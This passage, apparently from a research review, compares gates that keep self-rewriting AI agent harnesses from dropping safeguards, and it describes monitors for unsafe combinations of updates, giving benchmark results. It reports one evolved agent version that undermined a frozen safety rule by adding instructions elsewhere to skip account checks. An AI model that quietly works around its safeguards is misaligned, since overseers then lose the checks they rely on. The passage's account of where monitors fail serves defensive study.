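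The table compares this method with three other gates over six credential loops each. The *harm audit* ran 120 harm tests on each new version but didn't remove safeguards one at a time:

| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
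| One-at-a-time removal | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The harm audit kept the assistant safe with its current model but left most versions with a margin of 1. The researchers projected a similar result for a semantic floor that tested only the complete candidate. Testing with one safeguard removed led to less misuse after the model changed, with a similar amount of testing. But on the three-step file task, this method kept three safeguards and had a success rate 35 points lower than the greedy gate's. It can also miss a safeguard that stays in place but becomes weaker. The match check weakened in all three loops where a language model freely rewrote the instructions.

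Freezing the safety instructions is simpler. On the three-step file task, freezing only the confirmation rule kept all six loops within the harm limit but lowered success by about 5 points. In four credential loops with free rewriting, freezing the safety text still let the assistant improve elsewhere. The final versions solved an average of 72.5% of ordinary tasks, with no misuse under DeepSeek and 1.9% misuse under Qwen3-30B.

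But the designer has to know which text to freeze. One of those final versions worked against a frozen rule by adding advice elsewhere not to spend a step on extra account checks. Freezing a safeguard is therefore not enough if the system can write new instructions that undermine it.

So and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system again after any change of model. With four safeguards, running thirty tests with each one removed in turn would take 120 runs, plus tests of the complete system. The governor could instead test candidates on a weaker model from the start. In the credential loops, a gate that did this accepted no deletions and the final versions caused no misuse, but it would also have kept a designer from simplifying the instructions. Tests on one weaker model also can't establish how every future model will behave.

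### Safe updates that become unsafe together

Updates can also combine to create a danger that none of them poses alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group that may use certain bank accounts. Another update, to the agent's memory, adds a new account to those the group may use. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but together they do.

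The researchers tested updates to agents' memory, prompts, skills and tools. They counted a failure only if the original agent and each separate update were safe and still did the task, but the combination broke a safety rule. They found 43 such pairs in three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
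| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 unsafe combinations of three updates in which each update and each pair was safe on its own. A gate that tested all the pairs would still have accepted them. The researchers chose the combinations to look for such failures, so the percentages don't estimate how common the failures are in ordinary use.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Suppose an agent has ten possible versions each of its memory, its instructions and its tools. There are 3 × 10² = 300 ways to combine versions of two components and 10³ = 1,000 ways to combine versions of all three, or 1,300 in total. An eleventh version of the tools adds (10 + 1)² − 1 = 120 more.

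Testing the whole agent after each update takes less work, but the tests may not use the dangerous parts together. With one such method, 6 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo remained. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of the components that are likely to interact and add to it after each update. During a task, when all the parts of a combination on the map are in use, a monitor checks that combination before the agent acts.

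This reduced the failures from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo, from 2 to 0 on Agent-SafetyBench, and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, while checking every action added 80 to 140 seconds. A language model helps select the combinations on the map, so if it wrongly excludes a dangerous one as unlikely, the monitor won't check it.
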